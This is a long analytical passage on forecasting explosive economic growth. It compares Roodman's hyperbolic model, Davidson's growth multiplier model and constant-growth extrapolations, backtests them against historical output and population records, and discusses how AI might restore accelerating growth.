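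Growth figures could lag behind what AI can do for several reasons. Companies have to learn where a system is reliable, change how their employees work and sometimes wait for new rules. Electricity and computers took about fifty years to change the economy, and self-driving cars were still spreading more than twenty years after early vehicles completed a desert race in 2005. AI could spread faster because it needs less new equipment in each office, though its data centres still need chips and power. Even after a company adopts AI, waiting for slower human tasks can use up much of the time saved. For example, a programmer who writes code ten times as fast may still wait a week for someone to approve it.

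Some benefits of AI barely count in GDP. It largely excludes work that people do for themselves at home, so a family that uses AI to plan its finances or help a child with homework may gain a good deal without raising measured output. GDP also leaves out most of the benefit of extra years of healthy life, which could be among the most valuable results of AI research.

In Korinek and colleagues' model, almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so ordinary productivity growth in 2026 is little help in judging whether the modest or the extreme scenario is more likely. Figures for the last years of this decade will be much more informative. Five years of 4 percent growth per person would be well above any of Jones's averages for American income growth since 1870.

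## How the choice of record changes the implied dates

Extrapolating the world record under the hyperbolic law gives a date for explosive growth that depends heavily on how fast the economy is growing now. A difference of one or two percentage points moves that date by decades, so a few years of unusually fast growth would change the forecast a great deal. Extrapolating the frontier record gives no such date, because growth stays constant at 2 percent.

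### The wait for 30 percent growth

Under the law, an economy growing at rate *g* reaches infinite output in 1/(*Bg*) years. An economy already growing at 30 percent a year still has 1/(0.30 × *B*) years to go, or about six years if *B* is 0.55. The difference between the two is the time growth takes to rise from *g* to 30 percent:

years to 30 percent growth = (1/*B*) × (1/*g* − 1/0.30)

At 3.5 percent growth, close to the world average since 2000, 1/*g* is 28.6. Subtracting 3.3 leaves about 25.2, and dividing by 0.55 gives 46 years. The table applies the formula to three growth rates, counting from 2020. Its last column gives medians from Davidson's simulations, which add random shocks and produce somewhat later dates.

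| Growth in 2020 | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2040 | 30% growth by the formula | Median in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 11.4% | 30% | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 4.3% | 5.7% | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2105 | 2110 or later |

Most of the wait for explosive growth comes while growth is still slow. Starting from 2 percent, growth takes 45 years to reach 4 percent, another 23 to reach 8 percent, 11 more to reach 16 percent and 5 more to reach 30 percent. In 2065 the world economy would be growing no faster than it did on average between 1950 and 1990, but explosive growth would be only forty years away.

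The other choices in the formula matter less. Roodman's four versions of the world data give values of *B* from 0.43, which puts the date for the 3.5 percent case at 2079, to 0.63, which puts it at 2060. Lowering the threshold from 30 to 20 percent, the bottom of Cotra's range for transformative AI, brings the date forward by only three years.

More recent figures give later dates. If growth had followed the law from 3.5 percent in 2020, it would have reached 3.9 percent by 2025. The IMF's estimate for that year is 3.4 percent, and restarting the calculation from that rate gives 2072. Measured at market exchange rates, growth was 2.9 percent, which gives 2082. Each year in which growth stays the same makes the date a year later.

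### Why Roodman's model starts from 7 percent

Roodman's preferred estimates, with output in billions of 1990 dollars and the small constant for losses left out, give

growth rate = 0.000147 × output^0.552

World output in 2019 was 73,640 on this scale. Raising that to the power 0.552 gives 486, and multiplying by 0.000147 gives 0.071, or 7.1 percent. The formula does not include the recent growth rate, which affects the result only slightly, as part of the long record Roodman used to estimate the two constants.

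Davidson distinguishes two reasons why the model predicts faster growth after 2019. First, output keeps rising, and in the model a larger economy grows faster. Second, growth had been below the model's curve, and the model treats this shortfall as a temporary accident that has no bearing on the next period. The second reason alone immediately raises predicted growth to about 7 percent.

In the law, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold, so progress toward explosive growth can be measured in doublings of the growth rate. Going from 2 to 24 percent takes about 3.6 doublings, and going from 2 to 7 percent takes 1.8. A model that starts at 7 percent when the frontier is growing at 2 percent therefore assumes that half the distance is already covered.

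The head start is even larger when measured in years. By the formula, growth takes 65 years to rise from 2 to 7 percent and only 18 more to reach 24 percent. Compared with actual world growth of about 3.5 percent, starting at 7 percent is a head start of one doubling, which saves 26 years.

On the simple curve in Roodman's essay, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, nearly seven times its 2019 level, which requires average growth of about 11 percent a year.

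Davidson used the full model, with its random shocks, to estimate when growth would first exceed 30 percent:

| Chance that growth has passed 30% | Year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 |
| 30% | 2039 |
| 50% | 2043 |
| 70% | 2050 |
| 90% | 2065 |

Even the 90 percent date comes slightly before 2066, the date the same exponent gives when growth starts at 3.5 percent. The range is narrow partly because the model draws each shock independently. A bad decade does not make another more likely, so long runs of slow growth are rare in the simulations. Davidson considers the range too narrow for this reason, and the median too early.

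Starting from actual growth may overcorrect, since some of the recent shortfall could be temporary. If growth quickly closed part of the gap and reached 5 percent, the formula would give about 30 more years until explosive growth.

### What happens when the records are mixed

The 2 percent case takes its growth rate from income per person in the leading economy and its exponent from total world output over twelve thousand years. It fits neither record, because world output was growing faster than 2 percent in 2020, leaving aside the pandemic, and growth in the leading economy has not accelerated as the exponent requires.

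The 2105 date is best read as a test of how much the starting rate matters. The combination behind it could describe a future in which population levels off and poorer countries finish catching up, world growth falls to the frontier's rate, and the old acceleration then resumes. But a growing population drove much of that acceleration, so something else, such as AI workers, would have to take the place of population growth. The date would also be too early, because it counts from 2020 and world growth has not yet fallen to 2 percent.

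Using the frontier record alone also means replacing the exponent, *B*. If growth is constant, *B* is zero and growth never reaches 30 percent a year. The American record comes closest to acceleration after 1929, when growth rose by about a quarter while typical income rose fourfold. If that relationship lasted, *B* would be 0.17, and growth in income per person would rise from 2 to 30 percent by about 2290. Growth has not kept rising since, so even this date errs on the early side.

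A frontier record that starts much earlier gives a very different answer. Roodman fitted the same random model to four series, all beginning in 10,000 BCE:

| Series | *B* | Median year of infinity | Standard error of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 years |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 years |
| World income per person | 1.70 | 2028 | 5 years |
| French income per person | 0.95 | 2065 | 43 years |

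France represents the frontier here, so a record of the leading economy can also imply explosive growth this century. The result depends on when the record starts and whether the extrapolation rule allows growth to accelerate. But the French date is very uncertain, and the model fits both income series badly. Roodman had no separate French figures for 10,000 and 5000 BCE, so he used the world averages.

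The French estimate also starts from too high a growth rate. At France's 2019 income, the fitted law gives growth of about 3 percent a year, but by Roodman's figures French income per person grew 0.8 percent a year from 2010 to 2019. Starting from the actual rate moves the projected date of 30 percent growth from the early 2060s to about 2145.

Extrapolating world income per person gives a median date of 2028 for income to reach infinity, which implies growth of 30 percent a year in about 2026. World output per person grew by about 2.5 percent in 2025. The exponent is so high that a small rise in income produces a large rise in growth.

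### The growth multiplier model

Davidson built another model that keeps the acceleration in the world's growth record but starts from actual growth. It divides history into periods in which output rises by the same factor, such as two, and calculates average growth in each. Dividing one period's growth rate by the previous period's gives a growth multiplier.

Roodman's world-output figures, with interpolation between the recorded years, give these results for the last six doublings:

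| Doubling of world output | Years taken | Annual growth | Growth multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871–1904 | 33 | 2.1% | – |
| 1904–1936 | 32 | 2.2% | 1.04 |
| 1936–1962 | 26 | 2.7% | 1.22 |
| 1962–1977 | 15 | 4.7% | 1.75 |
| 1977–2000 | 23 | 3.1% | 0.66 |
| 2000–2019 | 19 | 3.7% | 1.20 |

The model forecasts each doubling by drawing one of the past multipliers at random. If the first draw is 1.22, growth rises from 3.7 to 4.5 percent, and output doubles in about 16 years, by 2035. If the next draw is 0.66, growth falls to 3.0 percent and the following doubling lasts until 2058. A draw of 1.75 then raises growth to 5.2 percent, and output doubles again by 2072. The process continues until growth passes 30 percent, if it ever does. Repeating the simulation many times gives a probability for each date.

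Over the full list of multipliers, which goes back to 5000 BCE, the growth rate rose by about 40 percent on average with each doubling of output, close to the 46 percent that Roodman's exponent implies. The two models therefore have similar long-run acceleration and differ mainly in how they treat recent growth. In Davidson's model, a slow period lowers growth in every later period, because each new rate is a multiple of the last. In Roodman's model, a slow period affects later growth only by leaving output lower.

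Davidson preferred periods in which output rises 1.6-fold instead of doubling. Shorter periods preserve more detail, such as the slightly slower growth after 2010. But in parts of the ancient record, output rises about 1.5-fold from one estimate to the next, so the data contain no information about smaller steps. Very short periods would also make ordinary booms and slumps look like changes in long-run growth.

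With these periods and equal weight on all the data, the median date for 30 percent growth is 2084, about forty years later than in Roodman's model. Davidson also gave older data less weight, which moved the median to 2093. The preferred version gives these probabilities:

| Chance of explosive growth | By |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2036 |
| 50% | 2093 |
| 70% | 2200 |

In the remaining cases, explosive growth comes after 2200 or, with a probability of about 15 percent, never. The early date in the first row is close to Roodman's 2034 because a few large consecutive multipliers can quickly produce explosive growth. Starting from actual growth therefore changes the forecast's middle and late dates much more than its early ones.

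The 15 percent chance of "never" depends on an unusual feature of the model. Whenever the model draws a multiplier, it adds another copy of it to the list, so several periods of slowing growth make further slowing more likely. Davidson does this because forecasters who had lived through those periods would include them in their data. Without this feature, the chance of "never" falls to zero and the 70 percent date moves from 2200 to 2147, but the median moves by only three years.

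Measuring changes in growth as ratios rather than percentage points affects the implied date far more. Growth rose by 1.6 percentage points over the last five steps in the table of doublings, or about 0.3 points per doubling. If it kept rising by 0.3 points per doubling, it would take roughly 450 years to reach 30 percent. Davidson used ratios because Roodman's law implies them, and acknowledged that they make the forecast date of explosive growth much earlier.

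Roodman's model and the growth multiplier model are two extremes in how long a deviation from the trend lasts. Davidson described a compromise in which part of each period's deviation carries over to the next:

this period's deviation = *ε* × last period's deviation + a new random shock

Shocks are independent when *ε* is zero, as in Roodman's model, and never fade when it is one, as in the growth multiplier model. Davidson thought a value in between would be more realistic but did not build a model that used one. Such a model would probably give a median between 2043 and the 2080s before any discounting of old data.

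### Giving old data less weight

The growth multiplier model discounts past data by the size of the economy at the time, rather than by age in years. At Davidson's preferred rate of 0.9, a multiplier from when output was half its present level gets 0.9 times the weight of a current one. At a quarter of the present level, the weight is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Ancient data keep some influence because output has doubled only about fourteen times in the five thousand years since 3000 BCE.

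The table shows how discounting changes the median date. Each weight is relative to that of a figure from 2000, and each delay is relative to the median date without discounting.

| Discount rate | Weight of 1820 | Weight of 3000 BCE | Median, 1.6-fold periods | Median, doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2084 | 2071 |
| 0.95 | 74% | 49% | 2088 (+4) | 2072 (+1) |
| 0.9 | 53% | 23% | 2093 (+9) | 2075 (+4) |
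| 0.85 | 38% | 10% | 2105 (+21) | 2081 (+10) |
| 0.8 | 26% | 4% | 2130 (+46) | 2090 (+19) |
| 0.75 | 18% | 2% | 2173 (+89) | 2100 (+29) |
| 0.7 | 12% | 0.7% | 2274 (+190) | 2105 (+34) |

The weights in the last two rows follow from the discount rates; Davidson lists lower ones, which seem to belong to steeper discounts.

Davidson considered rates of 0.8 and below unreasonable for forecasts this long, because they rely overwhelmingly on the last fifty years. Within the range Davidson accepted, discounting delays the median by at most about twenty years. A forecaster who thinks the demographic transition permanently changed how growth works might reasonably choose a steeper discount. At 0.7, though, the median depends so much on period length that the two columns differ by 169 years.

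Discounting is also an awkward way to represent a change in regime. If extra output no longer leads to more people, pre-1880 data could be nearly useless for forecasting a world without advanced AI but very useful for one where AI workers restore the old feedback. A discount of 0.9 gives those data the same moderate weight in both cases.

A forecaster who expects acceleration to resume only with AI needs a separate date for the AI's arrival. If world growth stays at 3.5 percent until suitable AI arrives in 2050 and then follows the hyperbolic law with the old exponent, it reaches 30 percent in 2096. If the AI arrives in 2030, growth reaches 30 percent in 2076. Davidson made a similar adjustment to the growth multiplier model, adding the years before AI begins to affect growth. Both calculations assume that growth would accelerate at its historical pace, although AI workers might multiply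 much faster than people did.

### How the start date changes the result

Instead of gradually reducing the weight of old data, a forecaster can leave out everything before a chosen year. Davidson did this with both models:

| World output from | Roodman's model, median | Growth multiplier, 10% chance | Growth multiplier, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2036 | 2093 |
| 2000 BCE | 2046 | 2035 | 2090 |
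| 1 CE | 2051 | 2038 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2037 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2037 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2043 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2059 | 2302 |

Leaving out the first ten thousand years hardly changes either model's median date. Among the early periods, leaving out the first millennium CE changes the date in Roodman's model most, delaying it by forty years. Growth in that millennium was very slow, so including it makes the later rise look steeper. The same omission barely changes the growth multiplier model's date, because that model starts from actual growth and already gives old data less weight.

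The estimated returns to research change as well. Moving the start from 10,000 BCE to 1000 CE lowers *φ*, the exponent on existing technology in the research equation, from 0.2 to −1.3. Roodman's conversion between *φ* and *B* is

*φ* = 2*B* − 1/(2*B*)

A *φ* of −1.3 therefore corresponds to a *B* of about 0.27. Each doubling of output then makes growth about 21 percent faster instead of 46 percent. Starting from 3.5 percent in 2020, growth would reach 30 percent in 2113, compared with 2066 for the full record. The table gives 2091 instead of 2113 because Roodman's model again starts from the level of output instead of actual growth.

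The dates from Roodman's model deserve little confidence when the data start in 1300 or later. Davidson found that the model fits these shorter series badly, and that small changes in the data or method can move the result by decades. With data from 1800, *B* is only 0.03, so growth is almost exponential. Putting that exponent into the simple formula with growth of 3.5 percent gives a date around 2860, more than six centuries after the 2213 in the table.

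Davidson also repeated the analysis using only data up to 1600, to see whether the Industrial Revolution alone produces the forecast. The earlier data still show acceleration, but their *B* of 0.18 implies explosive growth in 2951. Using the same exponent but starting from today's actual growth gives about 2160, close to the 2166 from the growth multiplier model. The estimate of *B* is sensitive to the oldest data, rising from 0.18 to 0.50 when Davidson dropped the data before 5000 BCE.

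World data from 1950 onward lead to the opposite conclusion. In Roodman's figures, average growth fell from 4.9 percent a year in 1950–1973 to 3.4 percent in 1973–2019, while typical output rose about 3.7-fold. Comparing the two periods gives a *B* of −0.28, so growth slows as output rises. If that pattern continued, world growth would fall from 3.5 percent in 2020 to about 2.0 percent in 2100, almost exactly the rate in the American record. Output would still rise about eightfold over those eighty years.

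That agreement is partly a coincidence, since two periods are too few to establish a law and the post-war boom makes the slowdown look steep. But it confirms that the record's start date matters more than the choice between the United States and the world. Growth never reaches 30 percent when extrapolated from the world record since 1950, but it can do so this century when extrapolated from a frontier record that begins in antiquity.

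### The dates compared

The table summarizes the main results. Under all of its rules, growth stays constant or changes with the size of the economy, whereas in Hanson's growth modes it could jump to a much faster rate. The dates for Roodman's model and the growth multiplier model are medians, and the others come from the simple formula. "Discounted" means a discount rate of 0.9.

| Record | Rule | Data from | 30% growth |
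|---|---|---|---|
| US income per person | Constant 2% growth | 1870 | Never |
| US income per person | Hyperbolic, using the rise in growth after 1929 | 1870 | About 2290 |
| French income per person | Roodman's model | 10,000 BCE | Early 2060s |
| French income per person | Hyperbolic, from actual growth of 0.8% | 10,000 BCE | About 2145 |
| World income per person | Roodman's model | 10,000 BCE | About 2026 |
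| World output | Roodman's model, which starts from 7% | 10,000 BCE | 2043 |
| World output | Hyperbolic, from growth of 3.5% | 10,000 BCE | 2066 |
| World output with the frontier's growth rate | Hyperbolic, from growth of 2% | 10,000 BCE | 2105 |
| World output | Growth multiplier, no discount | 10,000 BCE | 2084 |
| World output | Growth multiplier, discounted | 10,000 BCE | 2093 |
| World output | Roodman's model | 1000 CE | 2091 |
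| World output | Growth multiplier, discounted | 1000 CE | 2082 |
| World output | Roodman's model | 1800 | 2213 |
| World output | Growth multiplier, discounted | 1800 | 2302 |
| World output | Hyperbolic, with growth falling as output rises | 1950 | Never |

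## How well each rule would have predicted the past, and how to weigh them

Explosive growth could begin in the 2040s, after 2100 or never, depending on the record and the rule a forecaster chooses. Forecasters can compare the rules by applying them at earlier dates and checking the forecasts against what happened. These tests are only illustrations, because they rely on estimates that economists made much later, such as the growth rate of Western income in 1820, which nobody knew at the time.

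### Constant growth from earlier dates

The simplest rule takes average growth over one period and continues it into the next. The table applies it to Jones's figures for income per person in Western Europe and the United States, in 1990 dollars:

| Forecast made in | Growth over the previous period | Forecast for | Forecast income | Actual income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | −0.03% | 1500 | $360 | $780 |
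| 1500 | 0.12% | 1820 | $1,150 | $1,240 |
| 1820 | 0.15% | 1900 | $1,400 | $3,350 |
| 1900 | 1.24% | 2006 | $12,400 | $26,200 |

The estimates for the years 1 and 1000 are so rough that the first row means little. The forecast from 1500 is good because the West was still mostly a farming economy in 1820. The forecasts from 1820 and 1900 are too low by more than half. The 1820 forecast misses industrialisation, and the 1900 forecast uses an average that includes decades when industrialisation had barely begun.

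The rule works much better within the period of steady American growth. Income per person grew by 2.06 percent a year between 1900 and 1950. At that rate, it would have risen 3.2-fold between 1950 and 2007, and it actually rose 3.4-fold. A forecast made in 1929 using the slower growth rate from 1870 to 1929 would have been about 30 percent too low by 2007.

The American growth rate of 1900–1950 would also have predicted later growth in world income per person almost exactly. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* fits a trend line to world income per person and finds growth of 2.07 percent a year between 1950 and 2024. Adding population growth of about 1.6 percent to the American rate gives a forecast of 3.7 percent a year for world output, which grew by 3.9 percent a year between 1950 and 2019. Extrapolating the world's own output growth from 1913–1950 would have given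 a forecast of only 1.8 percent.

Some of this success is luck. World income per person grew by about 3 percent a year until 1973 and then by half that for the next 25 years, so the forecast was right on average but wrong for decades at a time. The forecaster would also have needed a good population forecast.

### The hyperbolic rule from earlier dates

Around 1960 the world economy was growing by about 5 percent a year. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55, the wait for infinite output is 1/(0.55 × 0.05), or 36 years, which gives a date of about 1996. Growth would have passed 30 percent a year around 1990, but it averaged 3.1 percent between 1973 and 2000. Repeating the calculation for 2019, when growth was 3.4 percent, gives a wait of 53 years, 17 years longer than the wait from 1960.

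A close fit to past data does not prevent this kind of failure. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* fits a simple hyperbola to world output from the year 1 to 1973:

output in billions of dollars = 227,906 / (1987 − year)

The curve accounts for 99.6 percent of the variation in the data, but it reaches infinity only fourteen years after the last observation. Its value for 1980 is twice the 1973 output. The work's preferred curve for output is a quadratic hyperbola, which corresponds to a *B* of 0.5 instead of 1.

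A fairer test is a forecast that somebody published before the outcome. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, used 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, to obtain the formula

population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

The countdown ends in late 2026, give or take 5.5 years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that, using the same method, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They expected their own forecast to be accurate to within about ten years.

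| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

The forecast looked good for decades. In 1987 Umpleby published a check titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But population growth had peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968, and from about 1980 the formula required growth faster than that peak. Total population stayed ahead of the forecast for years after its growth rate had fallen behind. The growth rate is therefore a better test of a forecast of accelerating growth, because the total can look right long after the acceleration has stopped.

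*Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko 2025) repeated the analysis with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Population at first grew exponentially, by about 0.05 percent a year, and then gradually faster. Only from around 1700 did it follow a hyperbola, which would reach infinity in 2030 if extended. A single hyperbola therefore does not describe the whole population record, even before the recent slowdown.

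Roodman's model of world output has done less badly than these simple curves, because its random shocks allow for slow periods. Davidson notes that output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles of what the model predicted from earlier data, and calls this a moderate reason to distrust it. That seems too lenient, because the model treats shocks in different periods as independent, so the chance of four consecutive results below the 30th percentile is 0.3^4, or less than 1 percent. When Roodman fitted the model to French income per person, every observation after 1870 was below the predicted median.

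### Both rules on the same data

The next table applies both rules to Roodman's figures for world output, in trillions of 1990 dollars. Each forecast starts from average growth over the previous period in his series.

| Forecast made in | Growth over the previous period | Forecast for | Constant growth | Hyperbolic growth | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.19% | 1870 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 1.13 |
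| 1820 | 0.52% | 1913 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 2.77 |
| 1870 | 0.84% | 1950 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 1913 | 2.1% | 1973 | 9.6 | 24 | 16 |
| 1950 | 1.8% | 2019 | 18 | 43 | 74 |
| 1973 | 4.9% | 2019 | 145 | Infinite by 2010 | 74 |

The hyperbolic rule is more accurate in the forecasts from 1700, 1820, 1870 and 1950, though only slightly in the first three, and constant growth does better in the forecast from 1913. The hyperbolic rule has an unfair advantage because Roodman estimated its exponent from data that include the outcomes. In the last row, constant growth gives about twice the actual output, and the hyperbolic forecast is useless.

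Both rules' forecasts were much too low while industrialisation was spreading, and much too high once births were falling and the post-war boom had ended. Neither rule includes anything that could have predicted these changes.

*Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2016) tests a rule that lets growth slow down. The rule divides each year's output by all the output the world has ever produced, and the growth rate of output equals this ratio plus the ratio's own growth rate. Using conditions in the 1950s, the model predicts growth of 2.8 percent a year for the first decade of this century, close to the 2.6 percent in the paper's data. Assuming that growth would continue as before gives 4.0 percent. But the slowdown was already known when the model was built. The result also depends on the data, because Roodman's series shows growth of 3.9 percent in the same decade, very close to the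 4.0 percent forecast.

### Choosing which record to trust

In 1950, American income growth plus population growth would have given a better forecast of world output than either the world's own recent growth or the hyperbolic rule. Using the record of the quantity being forecast is useful, but it cannot make up for using the wrong rule.

Similarity in the causes of growth matters more, because the rules failed worst when those causes changed. The record since about 1900 is therefore the better guide unless AI workers restore the old link between output and labour. Davidson weights the forecasts this way, leaning towards something between Roodman's model and the growth multiplier model if AI can replace workers very effectively, and towards economists' standard forecasts otherwise.

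A long record is less of an advantage than it looks. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that their forecast extended the evidence by only 4 percent, and that a pattern that had lasted over a hundred generations would last at least three more. Population growth started to fall eight years later. A long record is useful mainly because it contains more changes of regime.

Because the data are poor, Davidson accepts that growth might have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600, which would remove much of the evidence for smooth acceleration. But no plausible correction would raise ancient growth to anywhere near 3 percent a year, so the data are good enough to show that growth can change enormously.

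The choice of rule matters more for longer forecasts. Suppose growth starts at 3.5 percent a year. After ten years, the hyperbolic rule gives only about 4 percent more output than constant growth does. After 30 years it gives about 70 percent more, and after 45 years about eight times as much. Because the rules differ so little over ten years, a forecaster interested in the next decade can largely ignore the dispute, but that decade's growth figures may also do little to settle it.

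Davidson gives the long record more weight at longer horizons. A longer horizon leaves more time for the growth regime to change, and the long record shows that regimes do change. This is a good reason to widen the range of forecasts for 2100, but a weaker reason to use the hyperbolic rule, which has also failed over long horizons.

### The ignorance story

Davidson calls one possible response to these failures the ignorance story. On this view, nobody knows why growth rose so much over the last ten thousand years or why it has been steady at the frontier for 150 years, so nobody can rule out another rise or say how long steady growth will last. A forecaster should then put some weight on steady growth, some on explosive growth and some on patterns that neither record suggests.

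The ignorance story is mainly a reply to people who dismiss 30 percent growth because no country has come close to sustaining it. Davidson points out that the same reasoning in 5000 BCE would have ruled out growth of 0.3 percent a year, and in 1750 it would have ruled out 3 percent, yet growth eventually reached both rates.

Davidson chose these examples knowing that growth later rose, as with the imaginary debate set in 1600. The more modest claim that world growth would not rise tenfold within the next hundred years would have been correct in every century so far, since even the faster of the two tenfold rises took several centuries. Davidson replies that the second rise took far less time than the first, so the next could be quicker. That is possible, but it relies on the pattern of acceleration, which someone truly ignorant would not trust.

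A person who knows nothing about the causes of growth can reasonably decline to rule out explosive growth, but has no basis for choosing between a probability of 5 percent and one of 50 percent. Davidson considers the ignorance story reasonable but puts more weight on the theory that growth accelerated until extra output stopped leading to more people.

### Davidson's probabilities in 2021

Davidson combined this theory with a forecast of AI progress to give probabilities for growth in world income per person over the rest of the century:

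| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Growth above 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100 | about 30% |
| Growth above 5% for more than 20 years, but no explosive growth | about 8% |
| Steady growth, between 1.5% and 5% | about 25% |
| Slowing growth, below 1.5% | about 40% |

The figures add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding. Davidson was confident only that explosive, steady and slowing growth each had a probability of more than 10 percent.

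Davidson considered slowing growth the most likely outcome because he thought there was a 55 percent chance that sufficiently capable AI would not arrive in time. In that case, he gave a 65 percent chance that growth would slow as population growth slowed. These two judgements account for about 35 of the 40 percentage points he gave to slowing growth.

A newer forecast of AI progress could change these figures a great deal, even if both growth records stayed the same. If a forecaster raised the chance of sufficiently capable AI by 2080 from 45 to 90 percent and kept Davidson's other assumptions, the chance of explosive growth would rise to about 54 percent and the chance of slowing growth would fall below 20 percent.

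Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, found that existing studies generally agree that growth in world income per person will continue to slow. This supports Davidson's view of what would happen without transformative AI, but helps little in judging whether such AI will arrive.

### Mixing the two rules

A forecaster who can't choose between the rules can give each a weight and average the probabilities:

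chance of explosive growth = *w* × chance under constant growth + (1 − *w*) × chance under the other rule

Here *w* is the weight on constant growth. Under that rule the chance of explosive growth is zero, so a weight of one half simply halves the chance under the other rule:

| Other rule | Chance of explosive growth | With half weight on constant growth |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model | 90% by 2065 | 45% by 2065 |
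| Growth multiplier model | 50% by 2093 | 25% by 2093 |

Even a forecaster who is fairly confident in steady growth must therefore still give explosive growth a substantial chance. An 80 percent weight on constant growth leaves an 18 percent chance of explosive growth by 2065 and a 10 percent chance by 2093.

The forecaster should average the probabilities rather than the dates, because 2043 and "never" have no sensible average. The growth multiplier model gives explosive growth only an 85 percent chance of ever happening, so with half weight on constant growth, the combined probability never rises above about 43 percent and there is no median date.

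An equal weighting is arbitrary, since the backtests don't support it over a weight of 30 or 70 percent. The calculation also assumes that one rule is right for the whole period. If growth stays steady until AI can replace workers and then accelerates, each rule is right for part of the period, and the weight on acceleration should be the chance that such AI arrives and speeds up growth.

### No record is free of theory

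Forecasters rely on theory when they choose which data to extrapolate, though they sometimes present the result as a pure outside view that needs only past data. Someone who starts the American record in 1870 assumes that earlier growth had different causes. Someone who uses total world output assumes that ideas spread between countries and that the number of people matters. Roodman's choice to leave out the period before language also rests on a theory about how ideas spread.

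Von Foerster and colleagues faced the same choice in 1960. Biologists had found that fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in laboratory dishes multiplied until crowding stopped them. If humans followed the same pattern, their population growth would slow. Von Foerster and colleagues argued instead that a larger human population might grow faster, because people can communicate and cooperate. Both forecasts were based on past cases, but they were opposite because they relied on different assumptions about which cases were similar.

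The fruit flies were the better guide to the direction of human population growth, but that growth slowed because people chose smaller families, not because they ran out of room. A forecast from past cases can succeed even if it rests on a mistaken idea of why those cases are similar.

In a reply to Garfinkel, Roodman largely accepted the objection and warned against taking the distinction between inside and outside views too seriously. The hyperbolic curve, Hanson's series of growth modes and a forecast based on bacteria could all count as outside views, and an ideal reasoner would learn from all of them. Roodman similarly argues in the technical paper that an outside view need not override other views, and that forecasters often learn most from the disagreements between them.

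This is a reasonable defence of studying the long record. But it also means that we should weigh the record by the evidence that its causes still operate or could operate again, and give it no extra weight for being an outside view.
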